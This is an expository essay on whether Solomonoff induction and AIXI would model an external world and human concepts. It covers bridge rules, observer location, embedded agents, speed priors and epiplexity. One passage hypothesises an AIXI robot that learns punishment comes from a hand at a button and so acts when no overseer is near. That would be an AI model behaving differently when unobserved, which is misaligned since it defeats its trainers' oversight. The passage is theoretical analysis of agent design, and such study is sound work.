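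The hypotheses are programs that print one observer's data. Suppose a program simulates the whole universe and prints the state of every particle from the Big Bang onwards. It would fail as a hypothesis about a webcam's data because its first bits would not match the webcam's. The program also needs a bridge rule, which locates the webcam in the simulation and converts what happens there into pixel values. The rule has to specify a place and a time, pick out the light sensor, convert electric charges into numbers for red, green and blue, and output them in the order the camera sends them.

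A hypothesis that includes an external world therefore has to specify laws, initial conditions and a bridge rule, all of which add to its length. Whether it gets most of the weight depends on how its total length compares with that of programs that predict the pixels in other ways.

### Three hypotheses about a webcam

Each bit of program length or log loss halves a hypothesis's weight, so the hypothesis with the smallest total has the most weight. We can compare three hypotheses about a webcam that sends 4 billion bits a second. The other figures in the comparison are made up.

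One program lists the data, so it gets longer as the data come in. Another is a compressor that uses surface regularities in the images. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and most of each frame repeats the one before. The last program consists of the laws of physics, initial conditions and a bridge rule.

Suppose that 1 billion bits in each second of video are unpredictable noise. Every hypothesis needs these bits, either as entries in a list or as log loss, so they cancel out of the comparison. Beyond the noise, the list needs another 3 billion bits a second. The compressor needs another 1 million, mainly for events that it can't predict from the pixels. For example, if a ball rolls behind a sofa, the physical program can predict that it will come out on the other side, but the compressor can't. We assume that the physical program needs no bits beyond those for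 the noise.

| Hypothesis | Program at the start | Total after 1 millisecond | After 1 second | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the data | 1,000 bits | 3 million | 3 billion | 10.8 trillion |
| Surface compressor | 10 million bits | 10 million | 11 million | 3.6 billion |
| Laws plus bridge rule | 1 billion bits | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |

The list leads for the first 3 milliseconds and the compressor for about the next 16 minutes. After an hour, the physical program is ahead by 2.6 billion bits, so the odds in its favour are 2 to the power of 2.6 billion. Switching to another universal machine with a 500-bit emulator would change the time at which the physical program overtakes the compressor by at most half a millisecond.

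The physical program overtakes the compressor only because it keeps predicting better. If the camera faced a blank wall, the compressor might predict just as well, and the physical program would never overtake it. An intermediate program might describe only the room, with solid objects, a lamp and rough rules for light and motion, but no atoms. If it were 50 million bits long and lost 10,000 bits a second more than the noise made unavoidable, it would outweigh both of the others from the fortieth second until the second day. It too describes an external world, so step 4 does not require the inductor to find fundamental physics.

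In a universe with chance, the physical program reads random bits as it runs. Most of these bits determine events that never affect the camera, such as the decay of an atom in another galaxy. The universal prior adds up the weights of all programs that differ only in such bits, so the hypothesis loses weight only for the chance events that affect the data. Some of these events happened long before anyone switched on the camera. If the bridge rule gives a fixed position in space and time, the hypothesis loses weight for the accidents that put a planet, a room and a webcam there. A rule that searches for the right kind of object avoids much of this loss, but it has to define the object.

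### The observer's address

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of everything is incomplete until it says where the observer is. His extreme case is the string that results from writing all the whole numbers in binary, one after another:

$$1\ 10\ 11\ 100\ 101\ 110\ 111\ 1000\ldots$$

A tiny program can print an infinite sequence that contains every finite string of bits. If we could code the whole history of our universe as a finite string, the sequence would contain that too. But we can't use the program to predict anything unless we know where in the sequence to look, and specifying that position takes about as many bits as writing out the history itself.

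The same holds, less drastically, for a multiverse of all computable universes. A short program can run every other program, so it generates our universe along with the rest. To make predictions, we also have to specify which universe is ours, and that takes as many bits as the program for our universe alone. Hutter claims in *Observer localization in multiverse theories* that including the observer's location is necessary and sufficient to stop a theory of everything from becoming a theory of nothing.

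A complete theory in Hutter's sense is a pair of programs. The program *q* prints a universe, and the program *s* reads that universe and prints what the observer perceives, so *s* is the bridge rule. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, he selects the one with the smallest total length. If the theory gives only probabilities, its loss on the observations *o* is added:

$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s)+\left|\log_2 P(o)\right|$$

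This criterion can explain why people were right to give up theories that put them at the centre. A heliocentric model needs extra code in *s* to convert the planets' positions into what astronomers see from Earth. It is the better theory if its simpler orbits remove more bits from *q* than the conversion adds to *s*, and more accurate predictions would favour it further.

Hutter estimates that locating an observer in the universe takes 111 bits, far fewer than describing the laws of physics. If about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars have ever existed, one can sort them by age and specify the Sun with 75 bits. Specifying Earth as one of eight planets takes another 3 bits, and specifying a particular person among 7 billion takes 33. He guesses that the known laws of physics take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and suspects that the shortest program might be a tenth of that.

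These 111 bits specify only the location. The bridge rule also needs code to turn the matter there into pixels or nerve signals. Listing stars by age requires a way to recognise a star in the raw state of the universe, and the same is true of planets and people.

The criterion also leaves open whether the best theory contains a world at all. Any program that prints the observations directly, such as the surface compressor, can serve as *q*, with *s* copying its output unchanged. The "universe" is then just the data stream, and the pair is only a few bits longer than the original program. Hutter's criterion favours a universe with more in it only if simulating that universe saves bits, which is what step 4 needs to show. Hutter assumes an objective world, although he suggests that a non-trivial *q* in the best pair might be taken as evidence for one.

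Hutter does offer a reason to think that the simplest universe is probably the real one. Suppose we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program with at most *N* bits. If the shortest program that fits the data has *l* bits, adding unread bits at the end produces about 2<sup>*N*−*l*</sup> programs that do the same thing. Shortening a theory by one bit therefore doubles its share of the programs. But to keep the proof simple, he considers only observers who see their entire universe. The bridge rule is trivial for them, so the proof does not address the problem of a camera that sees only one room.

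### When the bridge rule costs more than the laws

The laws of physics do not single out any observer. A bridge rule has to translate fundamental quantities, such as the wave function of quantum mechanics, into the value of one pixel. For an agent, it also has to translate an action bit into the movement of a motor. Critics of Solomonoff induction object that the bridge rule could easily take more bits than the laws. In the invented example, where the whole program took a billion bits, the bridge rule would be over 6,000 times as long as Hutter's 160,000 bits of physics.

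This weakens the appeal to simplicity in step 2. The universal prior applies to whole hypotheses, so the hypothesis that predicts the webcam is not simple if its bridge rule is long. The apparent simplicity of the laws of nature, which people often cite to defend a prior for short programs, covers only part of that hypothesis. The prior also barely favours sensible observers. Specifying how a stream of bits relates to a clump of dust in outer space may take about as much code as specifying how it relates to a robot's computer, so the inductor starts with similar credence in both.

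A defender can answer that the total error is bounded: a bridge rule of a billion bits adds at most a billion bits to the total loss, about as many as a quarter of a second of raw video contains. This is a good answer for a predictor that only observes and has unlimited computation, but a weaker one for an agent that has to act in order to learn. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for entering a secret code of *n* bits, and a wrong entry reveals only that it was wrong. The code adds about *n* bits to the hypothesis, but finding it can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts.

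Another consequence is that the prior measures simplicity at the sensor. "All pixels are black" is a very short description of a video frame, though the physical cause might be nightfall, a power cut or a towel over the lens. A program can predict normal input until the first black frame and only zeros afterwards, and this exception might add 50 bits to its length. In physical terms, it would be a law of nature that changes when someone covers one particular camera, and stating that law would require describing the camera. The inductor therefore gives the exception more credence than a physicist would. With 50 extra bits, the odds against it are still 2<sup>50</sup> to 1, and one black frame followed by normal video refutes it. The bias matters more for exceptions that are very short, or that concern events the agent can't survive or actions it never tries.

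Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a decision theory that is meant to work without a privileged observer. Each of its hypotheses is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of all programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe is running. An agent can locate itself by finding which inputs the universe runs the agent's own program on.

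Ordinary probabilities don't work for this purpose. With them, a universe would count as running every program, because 2 + 2 has the same answer whether or not anything in the universe computes it. The theory instead represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions, so an agent can be uncertain about a program's output without assigning odds.

The theory awkwardly restricts what an agent can want, because running more computations can never make a universe worse. An agent that cares only about experiences of a red room and a green room must rank having both at least as high as having one, and having one at least as high as having neither. The destruction of the universe is therefore the worst possible outcome for every agent in the theory, whereas people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Its original presentation included no proof that its agents learn faster than ordinary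 ones. The theory shows that hypotheses can be built around a physical universe from the outset, but it does this by changing the framework, so it does not support the claim that the universal prior leads to such hypotheses by itself.

### An apparent world from induction alone

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, reverses the usual order of explanation by starting with an observer, without assuming a world. He treats the observer at any moment as a finite string of bits containing everything the observer remembers and perceives. He postulates that the universal prior gives the actual chances of what comes next, and then asks what such an observer would experience.

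Regularities tend to persist. If a program can apply a test to the string so far, such as "at least 90% of the bits are ones", and any string that passes can be continued so that it passes again, then some program prints a sequence that passes forever. This sequence has a positive weight *c*, so the probability of passing the first *n* tests never falls below *c*. That probability is the product of the chances of passing each test after passing all the earlier ones. The product can stay at or above *c* only if the chances of failure add up to at most ln(1/*c*), so the chance of failure must shrink towards zero as the string grows. If *c* is 2<sup>−20</sup>, for example, the sum is below 14.

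Simple regularities stabilise sooner because they have a larger *c*. The test "the last bit is 1 until step *N*, and 0 from then on" agrees with the simpler test "the last bit is 1" for the first *N* steps. If *N* is a complicated number, the longer test takes more bits to specify, and Müller expects it to stabilise only after the observer has seen the switch from 1 to 0.

His main result concerns whole laws. Let μ be any computable process. By dominance, which the previous section explained, *M*(*x*) is at least 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>μ(*x*) for every string *x*. On data from μ, the forecasts of *M* converge to those of μ with probability one. The sequences on which this happens therefore have a total probability of at least 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> under *M* as well:

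$$\Pr\big[\,M(b\mid x_1\ldots x_n)-\mu(b\mid x_1\ldots x_n)\to 0\,\big]\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}$$

In the usual theorem about Solomonoff induction, a process μ generates the data, and the universal prior's predictions converge to those of μ. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, considers the reverse case, in which the universal prior generates the data and the data may eventually follow the pattern of some simple μ. He calls this inverse Solomonoff induction.

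Because μ is simple, a short program computes it. While running, that program may keep many things in its working memory besides the bits it prints. An observer who wants to predict the next bit could try to model this computation, and Müller proposes that the computation is what observers call the external world. His "locator function", which picks the observer's data out of the computation, serves as a bridge rule. A short program starts in a simple state and produces more complicated ones as it runs. An observer who reconstructs the past would therefore find ever simpler states, back to a beginning that Müller compares to the Big Bang.

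The theorem guarantees less than this picture suggests. For a law of 160,000 bits, the lower bound is 2<sup>−160,000</sup>. Other laws have their own bounds, but Müller does not know whether the data settle down to some computable law with probability one. The proof also doesn't require a rich computation behind μ. If μ is a fair coin, the shortest program just copies random bits to its output, and the observer's "world" has nothing in it. To get a world like ours, one must also assume that the shortest program for μ computes much more than it prints, which is the same condition that decided the comparison between the compressor and the physical program.

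Different computations can also produce the same μ. Müller conjectures that for each μ the number of shortest programs stays below a fixed constant, so there would be only a few simplest worlds. He does not expect these worlds to look like the machinery of a computer, and he accepts that an observer can describe the same computation in many ways. The complexity of the bridge rule matters here too, since Müller notes in the later paper that μ is simple only if both the world and the observer's place in it are simple.

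Müller's approach explains how several observers could share a world. Suppose Alice's world contains Bob. The laws of that world give probabilities for what Bob's brain will record next, and Müller's postulate gives its own probabilities for this, based on Bob's data. If Alice's world is computable, so is the process that generates Bob's data within it, and by the usual convergence theorem the two sets of probabilities come to agree as his record grows. The two can differ when an observer's data contain too little information about the world, and Müller calls these cases probabilistic zombies.

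Müller thinks that the external world is a useful way to organise experience, and that only the observer's string and its probabilities are fundamental. Step 4 doesn't depend on whether he is right, because it concerns what the favoured program describes and would be true even if that description were a convenient fiction.

### Worlds that no observation can tell apart

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and with a suitable starting pattern it can carry out any computation. A program might run the Game of Life on a pattern that computes our physics, and then apply a bridge rule to the result. If it gives the same probabilities as a program that computes our physics directly, Solomonoff induction favours whichever program is shorter on the chosen machine. If that were the Game of Life program, someone who inspected it might conclude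 that there is a grid of cells beneath the atoms.

We can conclude that the shorter program describes what is really there only if we believe that program length on this particular machine is a guide to truth. Hutter's counting argument would justify that belief only if we accept its assumption about where we are likely to be. A later section covers the more troubling version of the problem, in which intelligent beings inside a hypothesis run the simulation on purpose.

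If two programs both compute the physics of the room and one adds a layer underneath, the difference matters less to the simplicity-prior argument than it seems. People also disagree about what lies beneath the atoms, yet they share a picture of the room. The difference is serious only when one of the programs doesn't model the room at all, and such a program has to match the others' predictions without simulating physical objects.

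### Uncomputable universes

If the universe is not computable, no program can simulate it exactly, so the inductor's hypotheses don't include an exact description of it. How much this matters depends on where the uncomputable part is.

A physical constant, such as the strength of a force, could be a number whose digits no program can print. Observations have limited accuracy, though, and Hutter points out that for smooth models a parameter needs only about ½ log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits of precision after *n* observations. Twenty such constants would need roughly 400 bits in total after a trillion observations, and a program with these rounded constants still describes the same kind of world.

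Continuous space might seem a greater obstacle. Hutter replies that a universe of tiny balls in continuous space can be written as a single infinite string of bits, by going through all the points with rational coordinates and recording whether a ball occupies each one. But this doesn't show that the universe is computable, because some infinite strings have no program that prints them.

Some uncomputable sequences are easy to predict. One example is the sequence whose *n*th bit is 1 if the *n*th program in a list of all programs eventually stops, and 0 otherwise. No program can print this sequence, but its first million bits can be computed from the number of the first million programs that stop. One can run all million side by side until that many have stopped, and the others never will. Stating the number takes about 20 bits, so over the first million bits the universal predictor loses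 only a few dozen bits more than the length of this procedure.

Other uncomputable sequences are as unpredictable as coin tosses for any program. One example is the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal machine stops when it runs a random program. If part of nature behaved like this, the inductor would treat that part as noise. Hutter's criterion allows for such partial theories by adding to each theory a table of everything it fails to predict. A program that describes the computable part of the world can still be favoured, because every competing program needs the same table. The inductor would then have a model of an external world but would mistake a fixed sequence for a random one.

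The worst case is a universe that can compute the universal predictor's forecasts. Something in it could then feed the predictor whichever bit was given the lower probability, as Putnam's opponent does to computable predictors. The good results for Solomonoff induction thus depend on nothing in the predicted universe being able to carry it out, so the inductor has to be outside that universe.

### An agent outside its own hypotheses

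People model themselves as physical things. They know that a blow to the head can stop them thinking, and that alcohol will make them worse at driving. AIXI cannot have a fully accurate model of this kind, because it is not among its own hypotheses. AIXI*tl*, a cut-down version, has the same problem because it takes far more steps per cycle than it allows the programs it considers.

AIXI's formula also builds in the boundary between agent and environment. The environment programs contain no hypothesis about where the actions come from. The formula supplies the actions by taking a maximum at every later cycle, so AIXI plans as if it will still be there at each cycle up to its horizon, with its memory intact, and will choose the best available action.

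Critics call one result of this the anvil problem. Suppose someone could put AIXI into a robot, and the robot considers dropping an anvil on its own computer. Even if the favoured program simulates the fall perfectly, AIXI's predictions of its next percepts depend on the bridge rule, which has always read its data from a working camera. Once the camera and computer are in pieces, the bridge rule might print zeros or random bits, or it might start reading from some other object. None of these continuations has to represent the end of the agent. The robot's past data fit them all equally well, so their relative weights depend on code length.

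AIXI has something like a representation of death. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. One can read the missing probability as the chance that experience stops. But it tends to vanish as data accumulate, and nothing ties it to anvils in particular. Adding a special percept that means "dead" does not help much. The agent has never received this percept, so a program that predicts it after the anvil falls needs extra code that the agent's past data do not support.

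Specialists on AIXI reply that the agent can learn about such harm as a pattern in its percepts. When the robot writes, its camera shows a hand moving a pen, and AIXI will learn to model that hand and most of its other hardware. A scratched lens degrades the picture, and a broken motor makes some actions useless. Solomonoff induction is very good at generalising. If minor damage has always lowered the agent's reward, Solomonoff induction should predict that major damage will lower it further, so AIXI would avoid the anvil without any concept of its own death.

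The critics answer that AIXI may learn the wrong lesson. If its trainers punish it whenever it approaches a cliff, it will probably notice that each punishment follows a hand moving towards a button. It could then correctly predict that the cliff brings no punishment when nobody is near the button. Small penalties near the edge are also weak evidence of what lies at the bottom. If AIXI considers a large reward there likely enough, it will jump to find out.

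People are in a somewhat similar position. Nobody learns about death from having died, small children need adults to keep them away from stairs and sockets, and many adults believe that experience continues after the body dies. But people can draw conclusions about themselves from watching others. Someone who has seen other people drunk can infer that drink would impair their own judgement. AIXI could learn much of what an anvil does to its camera and motors, but it has more trouble with changes to the process that chooses its actions.

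A robot running AIXI might have a switch that makes its processor pick random actions for an hour. If the robot's record lists the actions it actually performs, then after several such hours the record will contain many bad actions followed by bad results. AIXI learns from this that those actions are bad, but it never learns that the switch caused them, because its hypotheses predict only percepts, taking the actions as given. When it next considers pressing the switch, it still calculates as if it will choose the best action at every later cycle. More data won't correct this assumption, because it is part of AIXI's formula rather than one of its hypotheses.

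If the record instead lists the actions that the formula selected, the environment program can model the robot as ignoring its instructions and moving at random for an hour after someone presses the switch, and AIXI will learn to leave the switch alone. So the specialists' reply works for damage on the environment's side of the boundary, and where the boundary lies depends on how the designers built the machine.

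### Agents that predict their own actions

Hutter's AIXI keeps the agent separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, instead gives agents hypotheses about "universes", each of which describes how the agent and its surroundings develop together. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and it can be uncertain about itself in the same way as about everything else. A hypothesis of this type can include the rule that actions become random after someone presses the switch, and the agent's record would confirm it.

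The main application Meulemans and colleagues have in mind is a world with other learning agents. To predict another agent that is trying to predict you, you have to predict yourself. Bayesian convergence requires that the true universe be among the hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth, and this is hard to satisfy when the universe contains agents as complex as the one making the predictions. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even if those programs can use the same device. Where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random. With the oracle, agents that start from a simplicity prior can make consistent predictions about each other, but no ordinary program can replace it.

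When an agent predicts its own actions, those actions become evidence about the rest of the world. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same agent must each decide whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In classical game theory, a rational agent defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and defecting has one of *p* + 5(1 − *p*). An agent that treats its own choice as evidence cooperates if *p* is above 5/7.

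The simplicity prior makes such similarities likely from the start. A program for a universe with two similar agents can describe the agent once and use the description twice, so it is shorter than a program for a universe with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior the agent's policy and its environment always share some information. Unlike AIXI, an agent of this kind has a reason to think of itself as one of many similar things in the world.

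This is closer to how people see themselves, but an action stream is still data. A program can predict that the robot will act at random after someone presses the switch without simulating the processor that the switch affects, just as the surface compressor can predict many pixels without simulating a room. Whether the favoured hypothesis contains the agent's body again depends on whether simulating that body saves more bits than the simulation takes to describe. It would do so for data from a robot that often runs hot, loses power or has parts replaced.

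## Would a predictor with unlimited computation need concepts such as trees and people?

Step 5 of the simplicity-prior argument is the claim that the favoured model contains human concepts because they help to predict what happens next. How much they help depends on how much the predictor can compute. A 100-kilogram tree has about 10<sup>28</sup> atoms, too many for anyone to track one by one. The concept of a tree lets someone with little time and memory predict that the tree will still be standing tomorrow, and that it will burn if it is dry. Solomonoff induction has no limit on time or memory. If its favoured program applies the laws of physics to every atom in a forest, falling leaves and forest fires follow from those laws, and a separate part for trees would only make the program longer.

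In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth argues that a model simulating every molecule in a forest contains all the information about trees, as the forest itself does, but doesn't indicate which molecules make up a tree. He expects systems with limited capacity to use the concept of a tree because it summarises what matters at a distance. Someone across a field can't detect the exact position of a molecule in the trunk, for example, because noise in the air between drowns out its effects. A molecule-level model doesn't need the summary because it keeps all the details.

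### Entailing, extracting and using a concept

Saying that a program "has" the concept of a tree could mean that the program entails facts about trees, that we can extract those facts from it, or that it uses a part corresponding to trees when it computes its predictions.

The glider in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, is a simple equivalent of a tree. It is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. If a program stores the grid and updates every cell, its output determines the path of every glider. We could find the gliders by adding a routine that searches the grid for the sixteen arrangements a glider can take. The program doesn't use this routine to update the grid, so deleting it wouldn't change any prediction. Another program might store a list of gliders and move each one diagonally. That program uses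 the concept of a glider, because its predictions would fail without the list.

Any program that correctly predicts pictures of trees entails whatever the pictures show about trees, but extracting that information takes extra code. The extraction code is short for gliders, but for trees it would have to start from the state of every particle and settle whether stumps, saplings and hedges count. If it is as long as a definition of "tree" written from scratch, the concept comes from the extraction code, and the program supplies only the facts. Step 5 needs more than entailment, because step 6 relies on an agent that understands what people value and acts on that understanding.

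### Structure and noise in a string

One way to make the objection precise is to measure how much of a string's shortest description is structure. But *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) points out that Kolmogorov complexity counts meaningful structure and irreducible randomness together, so a random string scores higher than a novel of the same length.

In the early 1970s, Kolmogorov suggested describing a string *x* in two parts. The first part is a model, a finite set *S* of strings that includes *x*. The second part identifies *x* within *S* and takes log<sub>2</sub>|*S*| bits. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi compare the first part to the laws of gravity and the second to the settings of a particular observation.

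Suppose *x* has 1,000 bits, of which 100 are ones in random positions. If the model is the set of all 1,000-bit strings, it takes almost no bits to describe, but picking out *x* takes 1,000. If the model is the set of 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones, stating the number of ones takes about 10 bits and picking out *x* takes 464, for a total of 474. The set that contains only *x* also takes about 474 bits, all of which describe the model. The second model is best because it captures the only regularity in the string and leaves the rest as noise.

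The sophistication of *x* is the length of the shortest model that does about as well as any description can:

$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x)=\min_{S\ni x}\{\,K(S)\;:\;K(S)+\log_2|S|\le K(x)+c\,\}$$

Here *K*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of *S* and then stops, and *c* is a small allowance. In our example the sophistication is about 10 bits. Moshe Koppel, quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), described sophistication as the minimal amount of planning that must have gone into a string. For each limit on the length of the model, Kolmogorov's structure function gives the length of the shortest two-part description. *Meaningful Information* describes the usual shape of the function's curve, which starts near the length of the string, never rises, and becomes flat once it reaches *K*(*x*). The sophistication is the limit on model length at which the curve reaches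 *K*(*x*).

A long video of a forest would not be highly sophisticated if a short program generated it. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) explains why. For any short program that uses random bits, the set of outputs about as probable as the one that occurred can be described by the program plus a few bits for the probability. The actual output is almost certain to be a typical member of that set, so its sophistication is hardly more than the length of the program. On this measure, the structure in the video consists of the laws of physics and the bridge rule. An oak adds nothing to the model because it is a consequence of the laws plus some noise.

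Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, generalises the result by proving that the structure function is flat for every string that carries little information about which programs eventually stop. He concludes that two-part codes are useful only with restrictions on the models. According to *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013), a slight increase in the allowance *c* can reduce a string's sophistication from nearly the string's length to nearly zero. So sophistication gives no formal support to the idea that unlimited computation would arrive at the concept of a tree, although it does not rule out a shortest program that contains a part for trees.

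### A short rule and two coarse descriptions

Suppose we give a predictor a random starting pattern on a Game of Life board with a million cells and ask for the pattern 10,000 steps later, when 3% of the cells are on. We can compare three programs. The first applies the exact rule. The second ignores the starting pattern and gives every cell a 3% chance of being on, so its loss is 0.194 bits per cell. The third has a catalogue of common objects, such as gliders and stationary blocks, with rules for what happens when they collide. The program lengths and running times are rough, and the loss for the catalogue is invented.

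| Program | Length | Loss | Total | Computing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 bits | 10 billion |
| Density of live cells | 500 bits | 194,000 bits | 194,500 bits | 1 million |
| Catalogue of objects | 50,000 bits | 120,000 bits | 170,000 bits | 100 million |

With unlimited time, the exact rule is the best description by 169,000 bits. If the predictor may take only a billion steps, the exact rule takes too long to run and the catalogue is best. With 10 million steps, the catalogue also takes too long, and the predictor can use only the density. The catalogue, which is the description with object concepts, is therefore best only for predictors with an intermediate amount of time.

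The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the Game of Life to argue that patterns such as gliders are real, because describing the board by its objects takes fewer bits than listing its cells. But a predictor with unlimited computation could instead use the rule that generates the board, which is even shorter than the description by objects.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette found something similar when they simulated cream mixing into coffee. Their square grid starts with cream in the top half, and a rule keeps swapping random pairs of neighbouring particles. They compressed pictures of the grid with an ordinary file compressor, and the compressed size kept growing as the liquids mixed. When they first blurred each picture and sorted its cells into mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream, the compressed size rose while tendrils of cream formed, and then fell. The rule was equally short throughout,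 so the tendrils were complex only in the blurred description.

Aaronson and colleagues ask whether such a measurement reveals anything about the coffee or only about human eyesight. They answer that blurring over neighbouring cells is a natural choice, because particles interact with their neighbours and large features are easier to observe than small ones. But their results also depended on how they blurred. When the particles ignored one another, the measured complexity still rose and fell, although they prove that the blurred complexity in this version never becomes large. They suspect that some of the measured complexity came from sorting cells into three groups, since small fluctuations near the border between two groups move cells from one to the other.

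### Charging for computation

If human concepts are unnecessary because computing time is unlimited, a predictor might need them under a prior that penalises slow programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior in 2002, the speed prior, which favours programs that are fast as well as short. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) studies a version in which a program of length |*p*| that runs for *t* steps has weight 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>/*t*. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

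This penalty is too small to make much difference. In the Game of Life example, 10 billion steps add 33 bits to the exact rule, which raises its total from 1,000 bits to 1,033. The catalogue's penalty is 27 bits, and its total stays above 170,000. Even a simulation that takes 10<sup>100</sup> steps has a penalty of only 332 bits. The same paper proves that if the data come from a process that can be computed in time polynomial in their length, this predictor's loss bounds are only a logarithmic factor worse than those for Solomonoff induction. The prior penalizes each hypothesis for its computation time but doesn't limit the predictor's own, and the known method for computing the predictor takes doubly exponential time.

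A fixed time limit has a much larger effect. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes Hutter's AIXI*tl*, a cut-down version of AIXI that allows each policy at most *t* steps per cycle. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get. AIXI*tl* first searches all proofs up to a certain length for proofs that a policy never overestimates its reward. In each cycle it runs the policies with such a proof and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. A policy that simulates every atom and overruns the limit is excluded, however short it is, so AIXI*tl* could choose a policy with a catalogue of objects instead.

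Such a policy must also fit within the length limit *l*. If *l* is large enough for a 50,000-bit catalogue, AIXI*tl* needs at least on the order of 2<sup>50,000</sup> · *t* steps per cycle to find the best policy.

### Structure for an observer with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the time limit into the definition of information. Let *X* be a random source of data, and consider only programs *P* that can calculate probabilities and generate samples within a time limit *T*. The best of these programs minimises its own length plus its expected loss:

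$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2\tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

The length of *P*<sup>⋆</sup> is the epiplexity of *X*, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can find. The expected loss of *P*<sup>⋆</sup> is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. If the figures in the Game of Life table were averages over many boards, and the three programs were the only candidates, the epiplexity would be 500 bits for a limit of 10 million steps, 50,000 bits for a billion, and 1,000 bits for 10 billion or more. An observer limited to a billion steps would therefore find more structure in the same data than an observer with either of the other limits.

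The definition also deals with encryption. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short random key into a long string, so the string has low Kolmogorov complexity. But no fast program can distinguish it from coin tosses without the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, such strings have nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

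One test of the idea used rows of cells in which a rule sets each cell's next state from its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Neural networks were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the networks learned the task quickly and needed to learn little information. With rule 30, which produces patterns that look random, they made no progress. With rule 54, which produces glider-like objects that move and collide, they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short, so one could not have predicted the difference from program length alone.

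Another experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predict the final row directly with networks that write out the steps in between. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their estimated epiplexity grew with more computation. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks had been learning more and more kinds of moving objects, while the step-by-step networks had found the rule itself. The fall in epiplexity fits this explanation, but it isn't direct evidence of what the networks represented.

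In the Game of Life example we gave the predictor the exact starting pattern, but a camera in a forest does not record where the atoms are. An exact simulation therefore has to cover every arrangement of atoms that fits the pictures. Solomonoff induction can do this because its computation is unlimited. Finzi and colleagues measured how much computation a limited predictor needs when some of the starting cells in a row of 32 are hidden. The computation that the networks needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if they were testing every possibility. There are about a million possibilities for 20 hidden cells and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100.

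Finzi and colleagues note that vastly more computation might reveal much simpler programs for natural data, such as direct simulations of physics, but they expect these programs to stay out of reach for any physical observer. For realistic amounts of computation, they expect more computation to uncover more structure, although it uncovered less in the experiment with rule 54. This expectation still has little theoretical support. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition of emergence, and their general theorem guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the length of the data. Their measurements cover only neural networks, not all programs within the time limit.

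The results still suggest that step 5 is more plausible for a limited predictor than for an ideal one. Limits on time and memory made human concepts useful, and an argument that starts from an ideal predictor leaves those limits out.

### Hypotheses as methods of reasoning

A defender of step 5 can reply that we have taken the word "hypothesis" too narrowly by treating each program as a possible world with its own laws and initial conditions. A hypothesis only has to assign probabilities to data, and any systematic method of prediction does that. If a program can carry out the method a botanist uses to predict what a forest will look like in spring, then the mixture includes that method and its concept of a tree. Dominance ensures that the mixture will never predict much worse than the botanist.

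This reading also works if the world is uncomputable. Suppose two devices display the same sequence of digits, which no program can compute. No hypothesis can describe the devices completely, but a short program can predict that the second device will show whatever the first just showed.

However, the mixture also contains poor predictors, such as programs that forecast the weather from horoscopes, so a program can be included without having much weight. A human-style program outweighs a physical simulation only while the bits it saves in length exceed the bits it loses through worse predictions. In the webcam example, the program that described the room without referring to atoms outweighed the physical one until the second day.

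A coarse description can keep its lead much longer if the details it leaves out make no difference to the data. If a sensor reports only the pressure in a sealed box of gas, the physical program has to average over all the arrangements of molecules that fit the readings, and its forecasts will be almost the same as those of a simple gas law. The gas law is shorter because it doesn't have to describe molecules or convert their collisions into a reading. Something similar can happen in cellular automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped cells into larger blocks and looked at them only every few steps. They found automata of every type, including complex ones, whose blocks follow a rule of their own. If a camera recorded only the blocks, that rule could be the best program for predicting its data, even with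 unlimited computation.

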